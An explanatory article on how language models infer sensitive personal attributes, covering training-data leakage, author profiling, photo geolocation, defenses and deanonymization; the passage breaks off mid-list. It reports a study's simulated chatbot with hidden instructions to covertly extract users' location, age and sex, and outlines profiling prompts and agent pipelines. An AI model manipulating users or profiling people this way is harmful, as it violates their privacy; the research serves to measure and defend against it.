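# Attribute inference: how language models deduce sensitive personal information

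## What attribute inference is, and what models leak about people in their training data

Attribute inference means deducing an undisclosed fact about a person from other data about them or by them. The fact may be an age, an income, a medical condition or a home town, and the data may be a hospital record, a photograph or a few paragraphs of ordinary writing. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make such deductions during normal use. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example in which a user asks ChatGPT about vacation planning and the model may infer the user's income.

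A model can arrive at a personal fact about someone in two ways. It may have retained the fact from training, for instance from a web page that listed the person's name next to their employer. Or it may infer the fact from material it is given during use, drawing on general knowledge of how places, prices, habits and turns of phrase are related. Leakage from training threatens people whose data went into the model, but inference can also expose people who appear nowhere in the training data, as long as they have written or posted something.

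Much of the research on leakage concerns personally identifiable information (PII), meaning data that identifies a person, alone or in combination with other data. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) classes names, phone numbers and addresses as direct identifiers. Details such as gender or physical appearance are quasi-identifiers, which identify someone only in combination. Gender, birth date and postal code together are enough to re-identify between 63 and 87% of the US population.

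Memorization is a model's retention of specific training data, which it can later reproduce. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) also counts output that rewords a training passage but keeps its meaning, and distinguishes memorization from inferring demographic traits from a writer's word choice and topics. A common precaution against memorization is scrubbing, in which software finds and masks names, places, dates and similar items in the text before training.

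### Attacks on predictive models

An early paper on the subject, *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), examined a much simpler model, a linear regression that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's background and variants of two genes. Medical researchers often publish such models but keep the patient records behind them private. Fredrikson and colleagues ran the model backwards to infer a patient's genotype, an attack they called model inversion. The attacker has the model, the patient's stable dose, some background such as age and race, and the overall frequency of each attribute. The attacker completes the patient's record with each possible genotype in turn and compares the model's predicted dose with the real one. The attacker then weights each genotype by how common it is and how well its predicted dose fits, and picks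 the one with the greatest weight.

For the gene VKORC1, which comes in three combinations, always guessing the most common one gives 36% accuracy. Model inversion reached up to 58%, a gain of 22 points. For the other gene, CYP2C9, it did no better than guessing, which was already 75% accurate. Fredrikson and colleagues built the model on 2,644 patients and held back another 853. The attack on VKORC1 was only about 3 points more accurate for patients in the training set than for those held back. Most of the 22-point gain therefore came from a biological relation between genotype and dose that holds for warfarin patients in general, rather than from whose records the model had learned from.

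Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, built a definition on this comparison. Their experiment draws a training set from a population and trains a model on it. A coin flip then decides whether the target comes from the training set or from the population at large. The adversary receives the model and part of the target's record, and must guess the missing attribute t. The attribute advantage is the difference between two success rates:

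Advantage = Pr[guess = t | target from the training set] − Pr[guess = t | target from the population]

On the VKORC1 figures, that comes to about 0.03. Yeom and colleagues also defined an alternative, which compares the adversary with a guesser who has no model. They preferred not to use it because a model that had only learned a true general trend would look leaky, even if the attack worked equally well on people in the training data and people outside it. In their analysis, the advantage depends on both overfitting (a model's better performance on its training data than on new data) and how strongly the sensitive attribute influences the model's output.

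The right baseline for judging whether an attack accomplishes anything is still a guess made without the model. Survey researchers have used known correlations to fill gaps in their data since the 1970s, and traditionally nobody regarded this practice, called imputation, as a privacy problem. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) trained a neural network to impute gender, race or ethnicity from the other fields in census and Texas hospital records. They then compared it with attacks that could also query a model trained on the target records. On race in the census data, imputation was right 82% of the time and the best attack 83%. That attack multiplies the model's confidence by the imputation probability, so it already uses imputation, and it beat imputation alone by one to five percentage points across four tests. In three of the four, the attacks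 that didn't use imputation did no better than always guessing the most common value.

Suppose that population statistics alone let an outsider guess people's marital status correctly in 60% of cases, and that an attack with access to a model gets 62%. At most two percentage points can count as leakage, because anyone with the statistics could have had the other 60. Even those two points are in doubt until someone runs the same attack on people outside the training data. If it gets 62% on them too, the advantage in Yeom's sense is zero, and the attacker has only learned a little more about the population.

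Jayaraman and Evans found an exception for attackers who can inspect a model's internals. They located the neurons whose activity best tracked the sensitive value and used them to pick out the 100 hospital patients most likely to be Hispanic. When the attacker had 5,000 comparable records to learn from, this was right for 64% of the patients picked, about the same as imputation's 62%. With only 50 records, the neuron-based attack was right for 50% and imputation for 24%. An attacker who lacks population statistics can therefore get them from a model. Some researchers regard learning about a population as ordinary science and no privacy risk, but Jayaraman and Evans argue that a model that permits a better guess about an individual creates a privacy risk for that person, whether or not their record was in the training set. Their argument is stronger for language models, which contain general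 knowledge about nearly everything.

### Recovering names from language models

In running text, the sensitive item is a string that may occur anywhere, rather than a column in a table. Lukas and colleagues studied this case with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. They trained it further on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, e-mails from the company Enron, and online reviews of healthcare facilities, and ran three attacks that differ in what the attacker starts with.

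In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the training text. The researchers have the model generate text from an empty prompt 15,000 times, producing about 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They use a tagger to collect the names in this output, then check how many occur in the private training data. They leave out names that the public version of GPT-2 also produces, such as those of celebrities, because the model may have learned them from somewhere other than the court files.

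In reconstruction, the attacker has a sentence from the training data with an item masked, say a court record with the defendant's name blanked out. A public model first fills any other blanks. The attacked model then continues the text up to the blank many times over, which yields a set of candidate names. The attacker puts each candidate into the full sentence and computes the sentence's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text:

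Perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the sentence. The attacker chooses the candidate that gives the lowest perplexity. Earlier attacks used only the words before the blank. The ranking also uses the words after it, which raised accuracy on the court cases from about 6% to 18%.

In inference, the attacker has the masked sentence and a list of candidates that includes the right one, and ranks the candidates in the same way. Lukas and colleagues use "inference" to mean choosing the right masked item from a list, which is much narrower than attribute inference in general.

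They repeated the attacks on models with two protections, scrubbing and differential privacy. Differential privacy is a training guarantee that limits how much any single record can change the resulting model. Formally, a randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

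With a small ε, an observer of the finished model can hardly tell whether a given record was in the data. In practice, the training software limits each example's influence on each update and adds random noise. Lukas and colleagues set ε to 8 and δ to one divided by the number of training records. This ε is comparable to what Apple and Google have used in products, but its formal guarantee is loose, because e⁸ is nearly 3,000. Yeom and colleagues proved that, when δ is zero, an adversary's advantage at telling members of the training set from non-members is at most e^ε − 1. Once ε passes 0.7, that bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing, so the case for ε = 8 has to rest on measurements.

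The results for GPT-2-Large on the human-rights cases were as follows.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Unprotected | Differential privacy (ε = 8) | Scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction (share of PII recovered) | Access to the model | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Reconstruction (accuracy) | Also the masked sentence | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Inference (accuracy) | Also 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% |

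A random guess among 100 candidates is right 1% of the time, so the scrubbed model gave the attacker no advantage in the inference test, while the differentially private one still allowed eight times the chance rate. Repetition explains part of the remaining leakage. PII that occurred twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often, and in the extraction test the private models never leaked an item that occurred only once. Differential privacy hides who contributed a record, but only indirectly hides whom it describes. If a dozen colleagues mention Jane Doe's diagnosis in their e-mails, deleting any one e-mail changes little, and the model may still learn the diagnosis. Both protections also made the model worse at predicting text, raising perplexity on unseen cases from 9 to 14 with differential privacy and to 16 with scrubbing.

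The zeros in the scrubbing column overstate how well scrubbing works, because Lukas and colleagues used the same taggers to scrub the training text and to find leaked items afterwards. A name that the taggers missed the first time would probably be missed in the count as well. They report that modern taggers find 97% of names in clinical notes but only 80% of care-unit numbers. Replacing the taggers with a large language model would not fully solve this, since *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* documents that modern models regularly overlook human names in short, ambiguous snippets.

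GPT-2-Large has 774 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and the experiments trained it on an unusually high concentration of court files. The percentages help explain how such leakage works and which protections reduce it, but they are not estimates of what a present-day chatbot would reveal about a given person.

### What newer models associate with a name

Staufer and Morehouse (2026) address that question more directly in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* They tested eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok-3, on 50 personal features of 100 famous people and 100 invented names. They then let 303 EU residents check what GPT-4o produced for their own names.

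Commercial models mostly do not let outsiders score an arbitrary sentence, so the audit uses completions. A probe might be a sentence about where a named person lives, cut off after the first two letters of the place name. The model has to supply the whole word. Staufer and Morehouse used up to five phrasings per feature and combined each with the first two letters of the true answer and with 20 random fragments. They discounted answers that the model also gave when "this person" replaced the name. An answer that recurs across phrasings and fragments then counts as the model's association with the name.

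The evidence of memorization is strong for famous people. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave their dates of birth with a precision of at least 83%, while a random guess at a full date has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right. For the ordinary participants, GPT-4o got 2 of 44 dates of birth right and none of the 47 heights, nine medical conditions or four phone numbers. Yet 45% of its top guesses were correct overall, and accuracy reached 94% for sex or gender, about 83% for sexual orientation and about 77% for native language.

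Guessing from the name explains much of this. Accuracy was 50% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% for those who thought it did not. Staufer and Morehouse count eleven features with at least 60% accuracy, but their figures show that one of these is the number of people the participant has killed, for which zero is a safe guess. GPT-4o got it right for seven of eight people. Some probes also contain the first letters of the true answer. Only about one in 21 does, but "bl" after a statement about eye color makes "blue" easy to guess. GPT-4o's correct answers about blue eyes are therefore weaker evidence that it does more than name the most common value.

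Some retention is still likely. Accuracy was 61% for features that participants had seen or put online and 32% for the rest, although people also tend to post things that are easy to guess. In a follow-up, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) concede that outputs alone cannot show whether a model has retained the information. A correct answer looks the same whether it comes from a memorized record, contextual cues, several indirect identifiers in the training data or population statistics.

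A person's prominence only partly predicts what a model retains about them. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) measured what frontier models recall about people from their weights alone, and found that citations explain only about a third of whether a model recognizes a researcher. Their audit suggests that for most private individuals, a name alone yields demographic guesses and few specific facts. A page of the person's own writing gives a model far more information.

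### Why protecting the training data does not help at use

Differential privacy and scrubbing both act on the training data. Consider a woman whose writing is not in it. She types a message to a chatbot, or a stranger pastes in one of her forum posts. The datasets with and without her record, which the definition of differential privacy compares, are now one and the same. The inequality holds even with ε and δ at zero, and it places no limit on what the model can deduce about her. Scrubbing cannot help either, because the training data held no record of hers to mask. (Masking the post itself before it goes online is a different defense.)

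The model needs only general knowledge to guess where she lives, such as the fact that a tram line she complains about runs in a particular city. Thousands of documents by other people contain such facts. Removing any one document would change almost nothing, so even a strictly private training procedure can learn these facts. Scrubbing might mask some place names, but it could not remove every link between places, ages, trades and ways of talking without ruining the text for training. In 2023, Staab and colleagues measured how well language models can make such deductions.

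Jayaraman and Evans observed the same limit in their simpler setting, where differentially private training did not stop attackers from using what a model revealed about the population. In the warfarin study, private training with ε = 1 held the attack on VKORC1 to only about 5 points better than guessing, so patients' genotypes were fairly safe. But in simulated clinical trials of the private models with ε at 5 or below, the risk of death and other bad outcomes rose to up to 1.26 times the risk with the usual fixed starting dose. The noise that weakened the attack also obscured the relation between genotype and dose that the treatment depends on.

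## Inferring personal attributes from what people write

Author profiling, the prediction of a writer's characteristics from their text, is older than large language models. PAN, a series of competitions in digital text forensics, began running profiling tasks in 2013. *Overview of the Author Profiling Task at PAN 2013* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2013) describes the first of these, in which 21 teams tried to identify the age and gender of anonymous writers. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) points out that the methods of that period all needed training texts by writers whose attributes the researchers already knew. A team that wanted to predict income as well as age first had to find writers whose income was known.

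Personal attributes can also be inferred from behavior other than writing. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used Facebook Likes, which mark a user's approval of pages, products and posts. They had the Likes of 58,466 US volunteers, about 170 per person, along with profile details and test scores. They condensed each person's Likes into at most 100 numbers and fitted a separate regression for each trait. Given one person from each of two groups, the model correctly distinguished them 95% of the time for African American and white users, 93% for women and men, 88% for gay and straight men, and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages, so the predictions of sexual orientation relied mostly on weaker signs, such as liking Britney Spears.

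The 88% is the model's chance of correctly picking out the gay man when given one gay man and one straight man, not the share of all the men it would classify correctly. Only 4.3% of the men were gay according to their profiles, so calling every man straight would have been right about 96% of the time.

A pretrained language model can do such profiling without any labelled examples. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on PAN's 2018 data, which has 100 tweets per author and equal numbers of men and women. GPT-4 identified the sex of 90.2% of 1,900 authors. The best entry in the PAN competition, a specialized model trained on 3,000 labelled authors, had reached 82.2%. The comparison is inexact because Staab and colleagues lacked the competition's test set and drew their authors from its training set.

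In another test, GPT-4 predicted facts about foreign-born New Yorkers from a few other fields in their census records. It nearly matched classifiers trained on about 100,000 such records at predicting place of birth, income and sex. GPT-4 therefore already contains much of the statistical knowledge that such classifiers learn from a dataset.

### How a language model profiles an author

*Beyond Memorization* gives the example of a Reddit comment about a nasty intersection on the writer's way to work, where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. The comment names no place, but GPT-4 deduced that the writer lived in Melbourne because the hook turn is a traffic maneuver used particularly there.

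The attack takes little skill. The attacker collects a person's comments and pastes them, with their dates, into a fixed prompt. The prompt casts the model as an expert investigator playing a guessing game, with instructions to reason step by step about each attribute and then give its three best guesses in order. The model returns a value for each attribute and its reasons. For example, it might give "Melbourne" as the location and cite a remark about hook turns. The attacker can use the same prompt for every author and ask about all the attributes at once.

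To measure how well this works, Staab and colleagues sampled 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the profiles themselves and recorded what they could work out about eight attributes. For each label, they rated their certainty and the difficulty of the deduction from one to five. Of the 1,184 labels, they kept the 1,066 with a certainty of at least three. They then had nine models infer the same attributes.

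GPT-4 did best, with a first guess that was right in 85.5% of cases (top-1 accuracy) and at least one right answer in its first three guesses in 95.2% (top-3 accuracy). Larger models generally did better. Meta's Llama 2, for example, reached 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion.

| Attribute | Labels used | Form of the answer | GPT-4's top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 2 options | 97.8% |
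| Place of birth | 41 | Free text | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 4 options | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | Free text | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | Number or range, usually within 5 years | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | Free text | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 6 options | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 5 options | 62.5% |

Two people took a week to label the profiles, a total of 112 hours of work that Staab and colleagues price at about $2,250. GPT-4 went through the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, making it roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The labelers also had to grade every deduction for certainty and difficulty, so people who only had to guess might have been somewhat quicker. Even a much smaller saving would matter, because the cost of human labor had limited how many people anyone could profile.

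### How far the Reddit result can be trusted

The labels were the researchers' own judgments, so the 85.5% measures agreement with human readers rather than with facts about the Reddit users. To check the labels, Staab and colleagues had a second person label about a quarter of the dataset. Where both labelers were at least fairly certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, and only seven of the disagreements were serious. GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of the labels on which they agreed, which suggests that some of its apparent errors came from doubtful labels. But both labelers read the same comments, so a user who lied about their age would fool them both.

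The sample also favors the attacker. Staab and colleagues took comments only from 381 communities that they expected to reveal personal attributes, including forums for particular cities and for new mothers. Even there, the 1,066 labels cover only about a quarter of the 4,160 possible combinations of profile and attribute. The accuracy figure therefore applies to cases where a human reader had found enough evidence for a fairly confident answer, and doesn't estimate how often GPT-4 could work out the income of a random Reddit user.

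In one respect, though, the models had a harder task than the labelers. The labelers could see which community each comment came from and could use a search engine for difficult cases. They needed the community's name for 51 of the labels, but GPT-4 got many of these right from the text alone.

Most of the deductions were easy, with about 74% of all labels falling into the two lowest of five grades of difficulty. In the paper's example of the lowest grade, a writer mentions having a master's degree, which is closer to finding a stated fact than to inferring one. In the next grade, a writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at the age of six. In an example of the highest grade, a writer recalls being pushed around ancient ruins by their mother and says half of the ruins are now in the British Museum, from which the reader has to infer that the writer comes from Athens. GPT-4 was right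 in 85% of the easiest cases and 69% of the hardest, across location, age, occupation, place of birth and income combined. The 69% figure is based on just 13 labels, so there is little evidence about the hardest deductions.

The 97.8% accuracy for sex should be compared with the accuracy of guessing. A coin toss would be right half the time, and always guessing the more common sex would do better if the labelled profiles were mostly men or mostly women. Sex accounts for more than a quarter of the labels, and without it GPT-4's overall accuracy falls from 85.5% to about 81%. Top-3 accuracy is an even more lenient measure, because three guesses always include the right answer when there are only two options, and they cover three of the four options for relationship status. The PAN test is better evidence that GPT-4 can recognize a writer's sex, because guessing would have been right only half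 the time there.

GPT-4 might also have seen the Reddit comments in training and remembered something about their authors. To test for this, Staab and colleagues gave the models the beginning of each of the 720 longest comments and compared the continuations with the real text. They could not run the test on Anthropic's Claude models. The close matches were two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses and a few other widely copied passages. This result makes word-for-word memorization an unlikely explanation for GPT-4's accuracy, although a model can retain a fact without being able to recite the comment it came from.

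### Synthetic profiles and automated profilers

Staab and colleagues did not release their Reddit data, to protect the people in it. Yukhymenko and colleagues therefore built SynthPAI, a public dataset of invented Reddit discussions that other researchers could test on. Copies of GPT-4 wrote its 7,823 comments across 103 threads, playing users based on 300 made-up profiles. Human reviewers checked which attributes a reader could infer from each comment. Other volunteers could barely tell the comments from real ones, and testing 18 models on SynthPAI led to the same conclusions as the real Reddit data.

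SynthPAI includes the true profiles, which the real dataset lacked. But the simulated users had instructions to write comments that strongly reflected their profiles without stating the attributes. Yukhymenko and colleagues also kept only those final labels that matched the profile, which removed cases where the comments would have misled a careful reader. Accuracy on SynthPAI is therefore useful for comparing methods, but it probably overstates how well they all work.

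Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, automated the whole process with a system called AutoProfiler, which divides the work among four instances of a language model. One plans the next step, another fetches a batch of ten posts, a third extracts personal details with a confidence score, and the last reconciles these with the profile so far. The cycle repeats until no posts remain. The attacker doesn't have to choose the attributes in advance. In one of the paper's examples, a user reveals his height by worrying about fitting into a small sports car.

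AutoProfiler inferred about 86 attributes per person for 250 very active Reddit users, who had 857 posts each on average. Du and colleagues had no true profiles to compare these with, so two of them judged a sample of 1,000 inferences. They found no errors among those the system had given one of its two highest confidence scores, which shows that these inferences were reasonable readings of the posts. For a firmer test, they ran the system on the Twitter accounts of public figures, researchers and PhD students, masking names, places and numbers in the tweets. With GPT-5, between 89 and 91% of the inferred attributes were correct, but GPT-4 judged those of the public figures, using its stored knowledge of them. Each profile took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59 at GPT-4's prices.

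Du and colleagues also report that AutoProfiler beat the simple prompt from *Beyond Memorization* on SynthPAI. With GPT-4, AutoProfiler inferred occupation with 95% accuracy, compared with 74% for the prompt. Khan, He and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce this advantage in *GraphProfiler*. When they ran both methods on GPT-4o with a common scoring rule, the simple prompt scored 88.7% and AutoProfiler scored 88.3%. Their own system, GraphProfiler, scored 86.7%.

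Khan and colleagues then tried all three methods on the long comment histories of 208 real Reddit users, taking age and sex from tags the users had attached to their own names. These labels don't depend on a researcher's reading of the comments, and direct statements of age and sex were filtered out. The simple prompt was right in 92.1% of cases, GraphProfiler in 84.6% and AutoProfiler in 57.0%. AutoProfiler scored so low partly because it failed to finish for 64 users, most of whom had very long histories. On the 143 users for whom all three methods finished, the simple prompt still led, with 94.8%. This is the strongest evidence so far that the Reddit result holds against facts users reported about themselves, but it covers only two attributes, and the scoring rule accepts any age range containing the true age. The elaborate systems added little accuracy, so most of the ability seems to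 come from the underlying model.

GraphProfiler cites the posts it relied on to infer each attribute. To do this, it first turns a person's posts into a network of linked items, such as a job, a university deadline or a worry about rent, and records which post each item came from. On the real histories, it typically cited about 3% of a user's posts. Those posts alone were enough for a correct inference in 52% of cases, compared with 7.5% for an equal number of random posts. A few revealing comments therefore account for much of the exposure, but in many cases a correct inference also depends on details accumulated across the other posts.

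### What conversations with a chatbot reveal

A chatbot can ask questions that lead users to reveal personal information. Staab and colleagues simulated one that posed as a friendly conversation partner but had hidden instructions to find out the user's location, age and sex. In each round, it noted what it had learned, told an invented story about itself and asked a related question, for instance about the traffic or a favorite beer. Testing this on unsuspecting people would have been unethical, so GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the user. Across 224 conversations with 20 invented users, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time (60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex).

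The figure for sex is only 18 points better than chance. The simulated users were told to hide the three facts, but also to give specific, personal answers that strongly reflected their profiles, so a wary person might reveal less. The simulation shows that GPT-4 could already conduct such a conversation in 2023, but it is weak evidence of how often this would work on real people.

People who turn to a chatbot for support share a lot about themselves without being steered to. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) generated 240 conversations from the profiles of real respondents to a US health survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user and was instructed to treat personal information as private by default. GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that could not see the profile. Another instance of GPT-5.4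 then read each transcript and made up to three guesses for each of 21 attributes.

It recovered an average of 6.9 attributes per conversation with its first guess and 8.5 with three guesses. In the most revealing conversation, it got 11 right with its first guess and 15 with three. The reconstructed user was a married 43-year-old mother with a master's degree and a hospital job, who had anxiety and depression and had recently been in counseling. As in the Reddit study, allowing three guesses makes some attributes trivial to infer. The survey's distress scale has only three levels, so three different guesses must include the right one. The first guess at the distress level was right 65% of the time, about twice the one-third expected by chance, because Wang and colleagues had drawn equal numbers of people from each level.

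The researchers compared the synthetic conversations with transcripts of real counseling sessions. Both kinds contained evidence about nine of the 21 attributes on average, but the attributes differed. The severity of the person's depression came up in 86% of the synthetic conversations and 27% of the real ones, while clues to the person's sex appeared in 25% of the synthetic conversations and 86% of the real ones. The study therefore probably overstates how much people reveal about their mental health in one conversation and understates how much they reveal about basic facts such as their sex.

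### What an assistant's messages reveal about its user

Newer assistants remember facts about their users and write to other people on their behalf. The recipient of such a message may be able to infer something the user never chose to share. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that books a hotel for a work trip and knows from earlier conversations that the user has diabetes. It asks the travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The message never mentions diabetes, but the coordinator can easily guess.

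Huang and colleagues built a benchmark of 950 such situations from ten invented users, ten sensitive attributes and ten routine tasks. The attributes include illnesses, pregnancy, religion and money trouble. The main results cover only tasks that the assistant could complete without acting on the sensitive information. For each situation, the assistant writes five replies. A second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, reads each reply without seeing the user's stored information and makes up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes. It has no list of candidates to choose from. A case counts as guessed if any of the five replies leads to a right answer. Huang and colleagues then repeat the procedure with the sensitive facts removed from the assistant's memory, and subtract:

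Leakage = share guessed with the sensitive memories − share guessed without them

Like an imputation baseline, the subtraction removes the cases that the recipient would have guessed anyway. The table gives the results for an assistant instructed not to overshare sensitive information and to include only necessary details.

| Assistant | Named the attribute | Leakage, first guess | Leakage, any of three guesses |
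|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% | 37.4% |

Without the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1-Sol named the attribute in 10.3% of cases, and its leakage with three guesses was 40.8%. The instruction therefore eliminated explicit mentions but less than half of the inferable ones. Giving the model more time to reason did not help. Deleting the names of the conditions from its memory did not help either, and left leakage at 25.3%. The assistant can still act on a tax record that lists insulin and glucose monitors, even if the word "diabetes" has been deleted.

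The 25.2% figure is higher than the risk from a single message because one revealing reply out of five is enough to count. The recipient model also had instructions to look for private attributes, which a hotel clerk may have no reason to do. A list of words determines whether a reply names an attribute or only hints at it. Mentioning carrying insulin therefore doesn't count as naming diabetes, and requesting a kosher meal doesn't count as naming Judaism, though most readers would easily infer either one.

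Many of the revealing details were accommodations the assistant had volunteered. In the hotel example, it could have asked whether the room had a refrigerator without mentioning medical supplies.

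## Inferring location from photographs and identity from writing

A photograph can reveal personal facts about the person who posted it even if nobody appears in it. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can infer these facts from objects in the background. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dormitory room with a football team's logo on the wall. OpenAI's GPT-4V recognized the logo of the Green Bay Packers and inferred that the occupant probably lived in Wisconsin. In a picture of a kitchen, the writing on a document was too small for the model to read, but it marked the area for enlargement, which showed that the document was a Colorado tax filing.

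To test this more widely, the researchers collected Reddit photographs that mostly showed no people. Using web searches, they labeled each image with what they could infer about eight attributes. They then dropped any label that the poster's last 100 comments contradicted, leaving 554. GPT-4V was the most accurate of seven models, at 77.6% overall and 76.4% on images that showed no part of a person.

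The labels cover only what a human could infer, as in the study of Reddit text by Staab and colleagues. Sex accounts for 128 of the labels, and without it GPT-4V's accuracy falls to about 73%. GPT-4V got the place of residence right in 87% of cases, but this counts answers that named only the correct country. It matched the city or state in 58%, and letting it zoom in on details added 6.5 points.

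The seven models ranked in nearly the same order in inferring personal attributes as on a general test of visual understanding. Tömekçe and colleagues therefore expected newer models to be better at such inferences. Later research has tested this expectation mostly on location.

### Finding where a photograph was taken

Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, compared 25 models on four sets of images. The best, GPT-4.1, placed 61% of images resembling social media posts within 1 km of the true location. About 85% of the images in that set contain text, which probably made many of them easier to locate. GPT-4.1 placed 19% of photographs in a large set from the image-sharing site Flickr within 1 km. It placed only 11.6% of street views from around the world within 100 km.

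*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao et al., 2026) tested models on 525 outdoor photographs, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location. This makes it a better guide to the risk from an ordinary outdoor picture. The models listed the visible clues, then narrowed the location from a broad region to a point. Gemini 3 Flash came within 1 km for 26% of the photographs and within 25 km for 58%, at about 17 cents each. Climate, vegetation and building density were usually enough to find the region, but finding the exact spot depended more on small local details.

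Models have also become much better at street views. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, tested 23 of them on 42 rounds from the world championship of GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street view is. The score falls with the distance d between the guess and the true location, in kilometers:

Score = 5,000 · exp(−d / 1,492)

Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to an error of 207 km in every round. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, equivalent to 70 km. Players had one minute and a map, while models had up to 40 steps and no map. Models could also turn, zoom and move along the street, which GPT-4.1 could not do in the 2025 test. But the four best models moved at most about three times per round, so most of their success probably came from recognizing what they saw. In *GeoAgent* (2026), another test with navigable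 street views, Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km and identified the right city about half the time.

Accuracy also varies by region. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models scored 42.7% higher on images from YouTube, mostly of Europe and America, than on images from the Chinese site Bilibili. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of region.

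### Hiding a location by altering the clues

If a model relies on a few small details to locate a photograph, changing those details may be enough to mislead it. Wu, Li and colleagues' system, GeoCloak (2026), edits such details before the owner posts the picture. In one of their examples, the decisive clue is a small floor sign in Khmer script, which places the scene in Cambodia.

In GeoCloak, one model lists the clues in a photograph and guesses the location, and a second plans an edit. The edit might erase a street number, replace the words on a shop sign or swap a post box for one from a neighboring country. It can also add faint noise, calculated to mislead image-recognition software. GeoCloak undoes any edit that changes the main objects or alters the picture too much. The cycle repeats until the first model no longer guesses the right country, up to a limit of 20 times.

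Wu and colleagues tested the edited pictures against 11 combinations of models and methods. On average, editing reduced the share of pictures placed in the right city from 41.2% to 9.9%. For the strongest attacker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share fell from 51.3% to 13.8%. Two earlier defenses that only add noise left the average at 19.7% and 24.5%, and visibly damaged the pictures. An attacker who suspects editing can do somewhat better. Five models told to disregard clues that looked manipulated still found the right city for 15.9% of the edited pictures.

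These figures leave out photographs dominated by world-famous landmarks, on the assumption that people who post them want to show where they are. The owner also has to give GeoCloak the true location, which goes to the companies running the models unless the owner runs them. Editing typically takes about eight minutes and costs $0.32 per picture. Shi and colleagues built a similar system that rewrites the clues to suggest a particular false location. With it, the share of pictures that Gemini 3 Flash could place to within 1 km fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. Neither system can protect a picture that someone has already copied.

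### From a few attributes to a name

A home town, a job and an age may each describe thousands of people, but together they may describe only one. In a city of a million people where one resident in 200 is a schoolteacher, there are 5,000 schoolteachers. If one in 50 of them grew up in Portugal, 100 remain. If one in ten of those is in their early forties, and one in ten of that group keeps bees, only one person is left. A fact that nearly follows from another, such as a teacher having a degree, hardly narrows the pool.

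The same effect appears in real data. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite an earlier finding that four places and times are enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. To name such a person, an attacker also needs a second source that links some of the same facts to a name. Researchers once did this by matching anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account or text to a person or to another account is called deanonymization. It used to require data in tables or a skilled investigator, but language models can work from ordinary posts.

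Lermen and colleagues first tested an AI agent that could search the web. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and the agent then tried to identify the user. It got 226 right, named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for almost all the others. Its precision (the share of its guesses that were right) was 90%, and its recall (the share of all 338 users it correctly identified) was 67%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

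The researchers also tried the agent on partly redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which scientists discussed their use of AI. It appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and it misidentified two others. The scientists had not revealed their identities, so the researchers judged the matches by hand.

To search a large pool of accounts, Lermen and colleagues used a method with four stages:

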